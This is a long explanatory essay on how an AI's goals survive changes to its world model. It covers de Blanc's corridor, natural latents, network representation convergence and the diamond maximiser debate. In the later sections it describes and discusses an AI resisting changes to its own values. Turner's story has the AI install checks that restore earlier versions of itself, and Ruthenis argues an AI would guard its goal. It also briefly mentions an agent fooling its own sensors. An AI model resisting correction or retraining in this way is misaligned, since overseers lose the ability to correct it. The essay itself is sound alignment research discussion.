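De Blanc computes only the first row, which agrees with intuition. In the second row, the goal is spread across two squares. The agent will still go to the second square if it can, but it would rather have the middle square for certain than an even chance of the second square or the left end, a preference with no basis in its old goal.

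### Sharp goals and smeared goals

The sensor terms explain why the right end translates so well. In the new model, the agent is certain to see the right end when it stands there. The translated old model predicts that sight with probability $\phi_{45}$, so the penalty for a mismatch is $-\ln\phi_{45}$, which is zero only if the new right end counts wholly as the old one. For an inner square $j$, the penalty is $-\ln(\phi_{2j}+\phi_{3j})$. This keeps the square between the ends but does not depend on how its weight is divided between old squares 2 and 3. Goals that depend on a distinctive sensation therefore translate sharply, including "anywhere between the ends", which falls short of 1 in the middle only because of rounding.

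The movement terms determine how to divide the middle square. A step left from it should lead to the new second square, and the translated model predicts this with probability $0.715\,\phi_{33}$, where 0.715 comes from the $\phi^{-1}$ that the program found. A step right should lead to the fourth square, which the model predicts with probability $0.715\,\phi_{23}$. The sum of the terms for these two moves is smallest when the product of the probabilities is largest, which happens at an even split. Even then, the translated model gets each move right only about 36 per cent of the time. De Blanc observes that an agent could map from one model to the other and back and nearly recover its initial information. This holds for the ends of the corridor, but the middle square returns to itself with a probability of only 0.276.

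Because the translation relies on sensation, it can assign value to a fake. Suppose the agent also discovers that it can pull a screen over its camera, with a picture of the right end on it. The new model needs a state for this, and only one state in the old model produces the same sight. If $\phi$ gave the fake no resemblance to that state, the old right end, the quantity being minimized would be infinite. The movement terms may shift some of the weight to other states, but part of the goal's value will always go to the fake. The translation can therefore bring back the weakness that led de Blanc to reject goals about sensory input.

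### What structural likeness leaves out

De Blanc mentions another answer for the corridor, which he thinks stretches plausibility: the agent could stand one step short of the new right end, since the corridor is longer than it expected. Whether this is wrong depends on why the agent wanted to be at the old right end. One agent might want to stand against the right-hand wall, and another exactly three steps from the left-hand wall. In the four-square model, both have the utility function (0, 0, 0, 1). Any method that uses only the models and the utility function must give both agents the same translation, which will be wrong for one of them. De Blanc gives no argument that an agent should care about whatever most resembles its old target in structure.

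De Blanc expects some likeness between the two models because both should resemble the same reality, and hence each other. But models can predict the same observations and still differ in how they explain them. Depression, for example, can be modeled as a single hidden condition or as a network of symptoms. Later work has proved that accurate models must share certain latent variables under some conditions, but de Blanc's method doesn't check whether any such conditions hold.

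In the discussion thread *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one reader asked why de Blanc had measured likeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which isn't even symmetrical. The choice affects the goal. If the measure were simply the probability of a wrong prediction, and the other entries stayed as they are, every division of the middle square between the two inner ones would be equally good. The 0.503 reflects how heavily the divergence penalizes predictions that rule out the truth. Another reader thought that upgrading an ontology raised so many hard philosophical problems that looking for specific algorithms was "doomed or at least highly premature".

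The method is hard to scale up, as de Blanc says. A model with ten on/off variables has 1,024 states, so a map between two such models has about a million entries. With 30 variables each, it has about $10^{18}$. The method also assumes that the agent keeps the same sensors and actions, and that both models use time steps of the same size. Hill-climbing is not guaranteed to find the best map, even for the corridor. The method is far from handling temperature, which would require a map between two continuous theories of physics.

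And the corridor example has an answer most people would accept. *Ontological Crises* (2018), a blog post, criticizes writers on the subject for usually picking examples where it is fairly obvious how humans would want to resolve the crisis. A method that works on such examples may give no guidance when people don't know what they would want.

### Can an agent leave its ontology?

In October 2011 the alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong published a short typology of ontological crises, ranked by danger. The worst case was a new goal that looks like the old one with a lot of noise added, because people would have trouble noticing the change. A commenter objected that the kind of agent Armstrong had in mind would never have a crisis. If designers write its prior (its probabilities before any evidence) and its utility function in the same ontology, the agent can never abandon that ontology.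 It will either become more and more confused or model its new observations in terms of the old ontology. Its utility function will still apply, but may no longer correspond to reality as the designers intended.

A corridor agent whose prior allows only four squares would have to explain the extra step, perhaps by concluding that the floor is slippery and some steps fail. If the prior is rich enough, the classical agent could reproduce quantum measurements with an elaborate arrangement of imaginary atoms, and would keep regulating their temperature. Neither agent has to translate its goal into a new model, but both may end up pursuing something nobody wanted.

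The objection is sound for agents of this type, but it mostly moves the problem earlier. De Blanc expected that in practice an agent would start with a probability distribution over many ontologies. Its programmer would define a utility function on one of them, and the method would translate it to all the others before anyone switched the agent on. Learning that the corridor has five squares would then be an ordinary update, but someone would already have needed a good $\phi$ for every ontology the agent might come to believe in. The commenter also doubted that designers would ever write a prior and a utility function in one ontology, and thought the more general question was how values extend to new situations.

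### Later methods

Some later proposals keep a map between models but allow it to have gaps. Armstrong's *Technical model refinement formalism*, from 2020, describes a model by its features, the environments it covers and a probability distribution. A better model refines it if a map $q$ sends some of the new environments onto all the old ones. A reward function $R$ then carries over by the rule

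$$R^*(e^*)=R(q(e^*)),$$

which is $U\circ\phi$ again, but only for the new environments $e^*$ that $q$ covers. Beyond them, $R^*$ has to be a natural or simple extension of $R$. If there isn't exactly one such extension, the refinement "splinters" the reward.

De Blanc's $\phi$ has to map every new state to something, while $q$ can leave the picture of the right end unmatched. "Where the camera shows the right end" and "the last square" would then both be natural extensions, which would be a sign to the agent that its goal had become ambiguous. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), a podcast interview, Armstrong compares splintering to what happened when physicists abandoned the ether. *Reward splintering for AI design* suggests resolving such cases as people do, through preferences about how to extend a value, such as consistency, simplicity and analogy with other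 values. If several extensions remain, the agent should use a conservative mix of them. This is more cautious than choosing the best match, but it leaves open how to define "natural", which is most of the difficulty.

With the specifications Hibbard proposed, an agent could avoid translation by matching the same description to each new model. "The second square from the left" picks out one square in either corridor, whereas $\phi$ spreads it across several squares, because the description keeps information that the list of utilities has lost. But a description can also fail to pick out exactly one thing. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives an example in which the goal refers to "the environment variable that is not observed in observation variables o or p", and Hibbard assumes that this will match one variable unambiguously. In a richer model with two unobserved variables,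 it would match both. If nothing matches, Hibbard says, the agent fails or keeps searching its environment for something that does.

Demski's *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* rejects the idea that utility has to be a function of complete physical states. Demski assigns value directly to events, such as "I am at the right end", so tables and chairs have the same standing as quarks. The values only have to be consistent when an event divides into parts. For events $B$ and $C$ that can't both happen,

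$$V(B\text{ or }C)=\frac{P(B)V(B)+P(C)V(C)}{P(B)+P(C)}.$$

The corridor agent could keep the value it assigns to being at the right end, however many squares there were. If it assigned a value to being between the ends, the values of the three inner squares would have to average to that value, but the rule doesn't determine them individually. A reviewer called this only a hint of a solution, because Demski doesn't specify the language the agent uses to describe events or how observations change the events' values.

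The reviewer pointed instead to *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, a theory by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel. Each of its hypotheses can have its own set of physical states, but the agent's losses depend on which computations the universe runs and what they output. All hypotheses therefore share one language for goals, and goals in any other ontology need a translation into it. The drawback is a rule that running more computations can never make things worse. Under this rule, the destruction of the universe is always the worst outcome, however bad the world would otherwise be. Many people would disagree, and Kosoy regards this as the strongest objection to the theory. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) develops a version without the rule.

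A translation could also aim to preserve behaviour. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) treats a reward function as syntax whose meaning is a preference over ways of acting. Two reward functions with different numbers mean the same thing if they rank behaviour the same way. This works for the right end, because "keep stepping right until you see the wall" succeeds in both corridors. But in the old corridor, an agent could reach the second square by stepping once from the left end or twice from the right end. In the new one, those movements lead to two different squares, the second and the middle, which are the squares over which $\phi$ spread the goal. There may also be no utility function that preserves the behaviour. Abel and Ho cite a proof that in any finite environment, some way of dividing strategies into acceptable and unacceptable ones can't be expressed by rewards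 that depend only on the latest state.

### When training rewrites the concepts

De Blanc's agent can compare its old and new models directly, whereas a neural network in training never has both available. Gradient descent changes the network's concepts a little at a time and, in the same steps, changes the circuitry that uses them. Nothing computes a $\phi$, and there may be no moment at which the new ontology replaces the old one.

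*Universal Empathy and Ethical Bias for Artificial General Intelligence* (2013) explains that when an agent learns its own representations, a change to them can break the links between states and their values. Repairing those links takes either rewards from outside, which the paper considers unsafe, or very difficult manual work. A network in training constantly receives outside feedback. If its coin concept changes and the circuitry that steers towards coins stops working, the score falls and gradient descent makes repairs. These repairs restore whatever raises the score, which may differ from the network's previous goal. Gradient descent does not repair a preference that never affects the score.

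*Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) examined an agent in a crafting game where collecting a diamond requires an iron pickaxe. The experimenters edited game states to add or remove the diamond and the pickaxe, excluding states where the agent could have made a pickaxe. In 95.61 per cent of cases, the agent's estimate of future reward was highest when both were present. The estimate therefore reflected whether the agent could collect the diamond, and nobody had to translate an earlier evaluation to include that condition. The method can also estimate when in training a concept like this requirement forms. But an estimate of reward is supposed to change as the agent learns what leads to reward, so the result doesn't show that an older goal survived the change.

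After training, the network's weights are fixed, so it is more like the commenter's agent with a fixed prior. It can still encounter a new theory, for instance in a document, but it has to represent that theory with the concepts it already has. A goal that points at one of those concepts will keep pointing at it, even if the new theory implies that nothing in the world matches that concept.

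## The biased coin: concepts that different models share

De Blanc's map needs the old and new models to resemble each other, and he had no proof that they would. The natural abstraction hypothesis gives a reason to expect some resemblance. *Natural Abstractions*, a summary and critique of Wentworth's work on the subject, describes it as the claim that many different cognitive systems learn to use similar concepts. *A Visual Guide to Natural Latents* supports this claim with an everyday example. People who know hardly any botany would still sort a mixed bunch of tulips and sunflowers into two kinds.

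Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, point out that babies can learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must do most of the work of finding candidate meanings before they hear it. Wentworth and Lorell also prove a theorem about when one model's latent variable must be a function of another's. If a goal points at such a variable, then after the agent's world model changes, the agent can still work out what it was pursuing.

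### Two batches of flips

Suppose an agent watches 1,000 flips of a coin. It doesn't know the coin's bias, the chance of heads, and at first considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Call the first 500 flips $X_1$ and the other 500 $X_2$. The batches are correlated, because a first batch with many heads suggests that the second will have many too. The bias $\Lambda$ explains all of this correlation. To someone who already knew the bias, the first batch would be no help in predicting the second:

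$$P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda).$$

Wentworth and Lorell call this condition mediation. Their other condition, redundancy, requires that each batch alone be enough to recover the latent variable. The share of heads in 500 flips has a standard error of at most $\sqrt{0.25/500}\approx 0.022$, so either batch gives the bias to within about 0.02. A latent variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent.

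| Candidate | Does it make the batches independent? | Can either batch alone reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| The bias | Yes | To within about 0.02 |
| Whether the coin favours heads | No | Almost always |
| The result of flip 17 | No | No, only the first batch |
| The full record of the first batch | Yes | No, only the first batch |

Someone who had seen every flip except the 17th would still have 0.72 bits of uncertainty about it on average, compared with 1 bit for a fair flip. The full record of the first batch trivially makes the batches independent, because once we know the record, nothing about the first batch is left to vary with the second.

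Even the bias isn't a perfect case, because no finite batch of flips can determine every decimal place. Wentworth and Lorell measure redundancy by the entropy $H(\Lambda\mid X_j)$, the number of bits still missing about $\Lambda$ after seeing batch $j$. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices*, a post from July 2026, calculates that the second batch adds half a bit for someone who has seen the first, however long the batches are, because doubling the number of flips halves the variance of the estimate. The agent therefore has to round the bias. If it rounds to the nearest tenth, the result misses each condition by about half a bit, while the two batches share about 3.4 bits. Coarser rounding makes the value easier to recover but leaves more of the correlation unexplained.

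Even a little noise rules out an exact natural latent. *Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share* gives an example in which one person sees a fair coin flip and another sees a copy, except that one time in a hundred a fresh random flip replaces the copy. Their observations share 0.955 bits of information, but neither person can compute anything informative from their own observation and be certain that the other will get the same answer. The theory therefore has to allow for errors if it is to apply to real concepts.

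### When a translation must exist

Wentworth and Lorell imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who give the same probability to every possible outcome of $X_1$ and $X_2$. The agents also agree on how to divide the world into those two parts, and each has latent variables that make the parts independent. Their models can otherwise differ completely. Alice might think of a biased coin while Bob uses a large neural network. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can guarantee that her latent variable $\Lambda^A$ is a function of Bob's $\Lambda^B$, whatever Bob's is, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

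The exact version has a short proof. If Alice's variable is redundant, there are functions $f_1$ and $f_2$ with $\Lambda^A=f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2)$. Given the value of Bob's variable, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are too. Since these are both equal to $\Lambda^A$, $\Lambda^A$ is independent of itself and must be constant for that value of Bob's variable. Bob's variable therefore determines Alice's.

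To prove the converse, suppose Bob uses the full record of the first batch as his latent variable, which the assumptions allow. Alice's variable can then be a function of his only if it can be determined from the first batch alone. Bob could equally have used the second batch, so Alice's variable must be redundant, meaning that it can be determined from either batch alone.

With approximate conditions the bound is

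$$H(\Lambda^A\mid\Lambda^B)\le I(X_1;X_2\mid\Lambda^B)+H(\Lambda^A\mid X_1)+H(\Lambda^A\mid X_2)\le\varepsilon_{\text{med}}+2\varepsilon_{\text{red}}.$$

The first term on the right is the correlation between the parts that Bob's variable leaves unexplained, and the other two measure how much uncertainty about Alice's variable remains given each part. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, each batch has 1,000 flips, and Alice's variable is whether most flips in the first batch were heads. The second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about Alice's variable, almost all of it from coins that are close to fair. If Bob's variable is the coin's bias, the batches are exactly independent given that variable, and it determines Alice's to within about 0.12 bits. For batches of 500 flips, the bound would be about 0.16 bits.

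This definition excludes variables that contain their own random noise. Wentworth and Lorell's earlier work allowed noise, and they had long wanted to show that a noisy natural latent always implies a noise-free one. They announced a proof in which the errors grew by a factor of 9, but Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found a flaw in it. Lorell's *Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic* (2026) gives a new proof, produced with the help of language models and checked by the proof assistant Lean. In this proof the errors grow by a factor of 1,771, which contributors have since cut to 96.

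Even a factor of 96 is too large to be useful for the coin. The exact bias has a total error of 1 bit in the noisy sense, half a bit for each batch, so the theorem guarantees only that the noise-free version has an error of at most 96 bits, while the batches share just 3.4 bits. Lorell's numerical tests suggest that the best possible factor is close to 2.

### One agent before and after learning

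Alice and Bob can also be the same agent at two times. Suppose the agent wants the coin to favour heads and later learns some mechanics. Its new model replaces the variable for bias with variables for the coin's shape, its centre of mass and how the thrower flips it. If the agent still makes the same predictions about the two batches, and the new variables explain all the correlation between the batches, then the old bias must be a function $g$ of the new variables. A goal $U(\Lambda)$ becomes $U(g(\Lambda_{\text{new}}))$. This holds even if the agent changes its other predictions, such as what happens when it drops the coin in water.

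The theorem also helps with de Blanc's agent that wants to keep a region at a certain temperature. Wentworth and Lorell give the temperature of gas in a sealed container as an example of a natural latent. Any moderately large chunk of the gas is enough to estimate the temperature, and given the temperature, the details of well-separated chunks are nearly independent. If quantum physics makes the same predictions about those chunks and explains what they have in common, the agent can recover temperature from the new theory. The agent isn't guaranteed to recover the position of a single atom, because that can't be estimated from the rest of the gas.

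An agent with a goal about flip 17 has no guarantee either. A new model that kept only the coin's bias would fully explain the correlation between the batches, but the agent couldn't work out flip 17 from it. The guarantee also weakens if the new variables leave some correlation unexplained. For example, a model in which the symptoms of depression cause one another may have no latent variable that makes them independent. If any group of symptoms was enough to identify depression, the agent could still compute depression from the symptoms, but the new model might have no latent variable for it.

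The agent also might not use $g$, even if $g$ is guaranteed to exist. A Bayesian agent with an explicit utility function could look for $g$ and substitute it. In a neural network, gradient descent would make this substitution only where it raised the score.

### Growth that changes predictions

Agents usually change their world models because the old ones predicted badly. The corridor agent first expected to reach the wall after three steps from the left end and later expected four, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* shows by example that even a small change in predictions can lead to a large change in concepts.

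A cable takes in a million random bits. One agent is almost certain that the same bits come out at the other end, and another is almost certain that the output is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's theory a probability of about $2^{-50}$. For the first agent, the message is a natural latent, since it can be read at either end. For the second, the two ends share no information, so the natural latent is empty. Both variables meet the conditions to within about a billionth of a bit, but the first agent's contains a million bits and the second agent's contains none.

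The agents are only about 50 bits of evidence apart. If the second agent saw 60 output bits that all matched the input, it would think the cable worked, at odds of about a thousand to one. One wrong bit would change the first agent's mind. If that agent had a goal about the message that both ends share, the goal would then refer to nothing.

A commenter under the post doubted that this was a defect. Researchers torn between two theories of the brain may reorganise everything they believe after reading one short paper, and it seems right that they do. That is a good defence of natural latents as an account of concepts, but it means that a small amount of evidence can cause an ontological shift, and the theorem offers no protection when this happens.

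The post describes a partial repair in which both agents build their latent variables by a particular resampling method. The variables still differ by about a million bits, but the agents agree to within about 100 bits on what each value implies about the cable. This works in general, though the bound on their disagreement gets worse as the number of observed parts grows. *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* instead measures information by the length of computer programs. It starts from shared data rather than shared predictions, which might suit an agent that keeps its old records when it changes its theory.

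### Small errors and strong optimisation

The error terms are averages over the situations the agent expects to meet, so a small error can matter a great deal when the search is powerful. Suppose an old yes-or-no concept and its translation disagree in one situation in a thousand. The mismatch has an entropy of at most 0.011 bits, so the translation would count as excellent. But if a planner considers 1,000 random options, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one is a mismatch. If mismatches tend to score highest, the planner will pick one whenever one is among its options, just as the hospital planner picked its classifier's mistakes.

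An agent's own actions can also break the conditions. A robot might be able to tell whether a room is clean from either its camera or its dust sensor. If it tapes a photo over the camera, only the dust sensor still shows whether the room is clean, so cleanliness is no longer redundant across the two. The theorem covers latent variables that explain correlations the agent predicts, and taping over the camera changes the correlations. A commenter under *Why Care About Natural Latents?* compared this to the problems of deception and wireheading.

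### Concepts that people care about

The examples that led Wentworth to the pointers problem mostly fail the redundancy condition. No evidence on Earth shows whether a plaque is still attached to a spacecraft that has left the solar system, or whether a friend who vanished ten years ago is happy. One reader of the post version of *Natural Latents* commented more generally that people often care about things that the usual sensors don't come close to determining.

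The goals discussed earlier differ in the same way. A gold coin is a good candidate for a natural latent, because a chip from either side shows that it is gold. A grader's general taste might be one too, if it shows up in many separate scores. But the grader's approval of one answer is more like flip 17, unless the grader leaves another trace of it, such as a written comment.

Wentworth and Lorell don't expect each everyday concept to be a single natural latent. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* describes concepts like cars and trees as more complicated structures that several natural latents could help to build. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation is one candidate for describing such structures. It divides a model into many small latent variables, each attached to exactly the observations it influences. *A Summary of Condensation* gives the example of 36 points on a plane that form four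 clusters in two groups. A good condensation of these points has separate variables for the centre of each group, the centre of each cluster and the shape that all the clusters share.

If two models perfectly condense the same observations, each variable in one, together with the more general variables above it, is a function of the corresponding set in the other. The agreement theorem for natural latents is a special case. But perfect condensation also requires every single observation to determine all the latent variables that influence it. This nearly holds for the centre of a tight cluster, but seems unlikely for most things that people value.

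*A Test Suite for Concepts*, from June 2026, criticizes Wentworth and Lorell for returning to gases, dogs and coins and rarely working through anything as fuzzy as friendship or loyalty. It proposes a standard list of examples, from balls, oranges and a particular dog to monogamy and consciousness. The post is a plan for future work, with no experiment and no calculation for the harder items.

Its readers added difficult cases. One suggested that stools, rocking chairs and airplane seats may have little in common except that one person can sit on them, so "chair" may depend on the needs of human bodies. Another asked whether an ant trap is dishonest. Most people would say no, because they don't think of themselves as communicating with ants. If honesty makes sense only between rough equals who communicate, a much more capable AI might have little use for the concept in dealing with humans.

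### Do trained networks share concepts?

The theorem is about ideal reasoners, so we need experiments to find out whether separately trained networks form matching concepts. Most of the recent work responds to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. According to *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), the hypothesis is that images and text are projections of one underlying reality, and that networks' internal representations converge on its statistical structure as the networks improve.

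Huh and colleagues tested this by checking whether two networks place the same items close together. In a common version of the test, both networks process the same set of items, for example as photos in one and captions in the other. The test lists each item's nearest neighbours in each network and counts how many appear on both lists. With 1,000 items and ten neighbours each, chance alone would produce an overlap of about 1 per cent. They found that more capable vision and language models tended to agree more with each other.

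By 2026 few researchers disputed that different models converge to some extent. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for this overwhelming, and includes comparisons with the human brain. It adds that researchers don't agree on what the networks are converging towards, and that different measures of similarity give inconsistent results.

Some of the apparent convergence may be an artefact. Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, challenged the original measurements on technical grounds. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), the objection is that the space of possible chance correlations expands, and these can look like agreement about the world. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) found that, after a calibration step, vision and language models still agreed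 on how items relate to one another, both among near neighbours and across the whole set, and that larger models generally agreed more. Agreement was much weaker under stricter measures of distance. For example, two networks might both place tulips nearer to sunflowers than to lorries but differ in how much nearer.

Weak agreement about distances doesn't count against natural latents, because the theorem requires only that each network's variable be computable from the other's. But the neighbour test doesn't show that this is true of any particular concept. It also can't show what a concept is about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* argues that measures of this kind can't solve the disjunction problem, which Fodor raised about frogs. If two networks both respond to yellow discs, their representations may match perfectly whether we interpret them as "coin" or as "yellow disc".

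Networks can also share a representation without using it in the same way. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models with similar representations disagree in their reasoning. It attributes some of the similarity to hard problems, on which the models spread their attention thinly over the input, which makes their representations more alike even when their architectures differ. The shared representations also contained task-relevant information that the models did not use. This matters for goal pointers because a concept can be an agent's goal only if it affects what the agent does.

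Another difficulty is that most of these networks learned from text and photographs that people made, so they may agree partly because their training material was similar. A network trained on something very different might develop other concepts. There is also much less evidence about models that predict the effects of actions, which a goal-directed agent needs. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes this area as largely unexplored and sets out to study it, partly by "stitching", which connects part of one network to part of another to see whether the parts are interchangeable.

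None of these experiments measures mediation or redundancy. One *Natural Latents* author warned in the comments that anyone trying to apply the theory directly to language models is probably "very deeply confused". *Why Care About Natural Latents?* describes a simpler case, a large and complicated network that has learned only to predict the rolls of a biased die. If a researcher found activations in it that made the first 100 rolls independent of the next 100, those activations would have to encode the bias, however messy the rest of the network was.

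## The diamond maximiser: whether a goal survives a growing world model

An agent might stop pursuing an old concept even if it could recover that concept from its new world model. Alignment researchers often study this possibility through an imaginary agent that wants diamonds. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, asked for a description of a program that, given more computing power than anyone could build, would turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, where a carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons. The program's score is the total time carbon atoms spend bonded in this way over the history of the universe.

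Yudkowsky chose diamond because it is easy to define. If people fail to write down human values, that may simply be because the values are complicated, but complexity can't explain a failure with diamond. Even so, the definition at one point required each carbon atom to have three neighbours, as in graphite, instead of four. A reader noticed the mistake.

An agent with the right definition of diamond still has to find carbon atoms in its world model, and find them again whenever the model changes. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* considers a case where the designers know about atoms but not what atoms are made of.

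### An agent that wants fundamental carbon

It is hard to give AIXI, the ideal agent that weighs every computable hypothesis, a goal about diamonds. Its hypotheses are arbitrary programs that predict what its camera will show. One of these programs might contain an atom-by-atom model of the world, but there is no general method for finding the diamonds in it. Arbital therefore describes a variant called AIXI-atomic, which considers only universes made of classical atoms. Its model represents each carbon atom as a token of type 6, followed by a list of the atoms it bonds to. The agent counts diamond by finding the 6s whose lists contain exactly four other 6s.

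Suppose this agent then sees experiments that reveal protons and quantum fields. Because its ontology is fixed, it has to explain the results in its old terms. The simplest hypothesis that fits is that a giant computer, built from classical atoms, is simulating quantum physics and sending the results to the agent's camera. The agent would then try to increase the amount of diamond in the universe outside that computer. What it would do as a result is unclear, but it would have no direct reason to make diamonds in our universe.

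Allowing the agent to believe in quarks would not be enough. Suppose its utility function finds no type-6 tokens in a universe of quarks and gives every such universe the same score $c$. For two actions $a$ and $b$, the difference in expected utility is

$$\sum_{h\,\in\,\text{atomic}}P(h)\,[U(h,a)-U(h,b)]\;+\sum_{h\,\in\,\text{quark}}P(h)\,[c-c].$$

The second sum is zero, so the agent behaves as if it thought quarks were impossible. Even if it were 99.9999 per cent sure that its universe consists of quarks, the one-in-a-million chance that it doesn't would determine every choice the agent made.

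People don't react to physics this way. A jeweller who learns about protons concludes that a carbon atom is one with six protons in its nucleus, and still values diamonds. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding and describes it as an open problem without even a candidate formula, though de Blanc's map between models was an attempt at one.

A commenter on the page thought the difficulty came from writing the definition by hand. They argued that an agent that had learned what diamonds are could use the same process to learn what they are under a new physical theory, and that its beliefs about what "diamond" refers to would adjust like its other beliefs. This is a good reply for trained networks, because nobody writes type-6 tokens into them, but it addresses what the agent knows rather than what it wants. The commenter agreed that getting agents to care about things in the real world was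 a problem.

Trouble is more likely to come from a change in how the agent represents diamonds than from new physics. According to Arbital, a realistic agent is likely to represent the world at several levels, thinking about wings when it designs aircraft and about atoms when it does chemistry. Such an agent would probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovered anything new about what they consist of.

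### Valuing heat after learning what it is

Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* proposes that discovering what something consists of should not, by default, change how much we value it. In its example, a species values warmth itself and not just the feeling of warmth, much as people want their friends to be happy and not merely to seem so. When its scientists discover that heat is the disordered motion of particles, some members despair because there is "really" no heat. According to Arbital, they are assuming that only fundamental heat is worth having, a value judgement that nothing in the physics supports. The others can say that heat is this motion, and that a warm bath still has plenty of it.

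The page distinguishes three kinds of agent. The first is confused about whether to keep valuing heat and wants to settle the question. The second has stopped valuing heat altogether, and the third values the motion of particles as it once valued warmth. The second and third are both consistent, and neither wants to become the other, so the confused agent can't choose between them by consistency alone. Arbital therefore appeals to the intuition that it makes little sense to end up valuing nothing. This may persuade a human, but there is no evident reason why a neural network would share the intuition.

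The example also shows how a motive can fail to respond to its object when that object is represented in a new way. Members of the species feel nothing when they picture vibrating particles, because their emotions respond only to the mind's built-in representation of warmth. Arbital gives a similar explanation for the distress some people feel on hearing that everyone is just a collection of atoms. Their desires respond to the brain's usual representation of a person, which a picture of atoms doesn't activate.

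Something similar could happen in a network. Suppose it represents the presence of a diamond as a direction in its activation space, and its steering circuitry responds to activity along that direction. If further learning rotates the diamond direction by an angle $\theta$ but leaves the steering circuitry unchanged, the response to a diamond is multiplied by $\cos\theta$. A rotation of 60 degrees halves the response, and one of 90 degrees eliminates it. If the representation of glass has meanwhile moved into the old direction, the network will pursue glass, even though its knowledge of diamonds has improved.

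### Turner's training story

In 2022 the alignment researcher Alex Turner described how ordinary training might produce an AI that wants diamonds and still wants them when it is far more intelligent. People don't have to survive in the story, because Turner wanted to test only whether developers could give an AI a goal of their choosing. He aims for an AI that makes a great many diamonds rather than a pure maximiser, which he considers an unnatural kind of mind.

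The story begins with a large network that has learned about the world by predicting text, images and other data, then learned to control a robot by imitating people. It already has a concept of diamonds. The trainers reward it for approaching a diamond and penalise it for approaching a sapphire, a shiny white object or five chairs. The diamond concept separates the rewarded cases from the others, so the easiest change for gradient descent is to connect that concept to approaching. Turner calls a learned influence of this kind a shard. Because the network doesn't yet know that it is in training, it can't be pretending.

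The tasks then become harder. The AI solves mazes and wins chess games, finding a diamond at the end of each. Its simple tendency to approach diamonds becomes part of its planning. The trainers also offer it choices such as two diamonds for certain or a 50 per cent chance of five. They reward it for taking the gamble, which yields 2.5 diamonds on average.

Meanwhile, the AI keeps learning about the world. Turner argues that new concepts shouldn't displace the diamond concept, because it already guides the AI to reward. Gradient descent therefore keeps strengthening the circuits that use it, and building the same behaviour on a stranger concept would add little reward. While training lasts, gradient descent also repairs the link between the concept and these circuits if the diamond direction rotates. Turner also thinks that the AI needs no exact definition, since it steers towards typical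 diamonds, as people can without ever having thought about purity or bond angles.

Eventually the AI understands its own training. If it still wants diamonds above all, it will predict that losing this desire would lead to fewer diamonds, and will try to prevent the loss. It might set up automatic checks that restore an earlier version of itself if its values drift. Its shards then bargain and merge into a single stable utility function that gives diamonds the most weight.

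The last two stages are in tension. Early on, reward keeps the goal connected to the concept. Once the AI blocks further changes to its goals, reward can no longer repair that connection, so the AI has to maintain it while its world model continues to learn. Turner gives it good tools for this, such as access to its own weights and the ability to test each update on a copy of itself. But the AI would still need to know what counts as a correct connection, which is the rebinding problem again.

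Turner lists a version of this problem among the story's open questions. If an AI that has thought of itself as a robot discovers that it is really a program running on many servers, it is unclear what its desire to be near diamonds would lead it to do. One commenter also doubted the earlier stage, and suspected that only the AI's wish to keep its diamond concept might stop more effective and more alien concepts from replacing it. Turner agreed that this was possible.

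### Soares's reply

Nate Soares, another alignment researcher, thought the plan would fail sooner. He argued that if training focuses only on diamonds, the robot will learn to steer towards them without learning to think. If the trainers add tasks that require thinking, they also reward internal goals unrelated to diamonds, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. Even the goals related to diamonds may be wrong, such as a liking for glittering things, for stones cut in a certain style, or for being close to diamonds, however many there are.

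Soares's main objection concerns what happens when the AI starts to reflect on its goals. People care about others, but mostly in a narrow range of situations. Someone who couldn't kill a hundred thousand people one by one might still be able to drop a nuclear bomb. If they noticed this, they could decide to care more about people they can't see, or less about the ones they can. The result depends on how they resolve the conflict, and they don't always side with the stronger feeling. Soares sees nothing in Turner's story to show that an AI with many shards would settle on diamonds.

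Turner replied that the chess and the mazes already required thinking, and that a liking for glittering things could coexist with the desire for diamonds. As for reflection, if the AI chooses its plans mainly by how many diamonds they lead to, it will reject any plan to adopt a utility function that produces none. This is a good answer to the worry that the AI will drop diamonds altogether, provided the diamond shard is strong at the time of the bargain. But the AI judges the bargain by its present concept of a diamond, so if that concept is ambiguous, it may approve a utility function that resolves the ambiguity badly.

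Another participant in the discussion expected the network to learn many shards, each with a slightly different interpretation of "diamond". People who hand out rewards probably think of polished gems, so the AI might prefer those to a plain, house-sized slab of diamond. The interpretations would agree on nearly everything in training but diverge once the AI could manufacture whatever it liked. What it made would then depend on the bargain among the shards.

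### Guarding the goal while the concept changes

In *Goal Alignment Is Robust To the Sharp Left Turn*, Ruthenis (2022) argues more generally that an AI's goal should survive a sudden jump in its abilities. The jump would defeat most methods of controlling the AI, but the AI itself would have every reason to protect its goal. Humans stopped acting to spread their genes when civilisation took off, but they kept their values, and some now work to protect those values from future threats. An AI that knew about its training could do the same. It would also work out how its goal applies in new environments and ontologies and what the goal "really means", a process Ruthenis calls goal translation.

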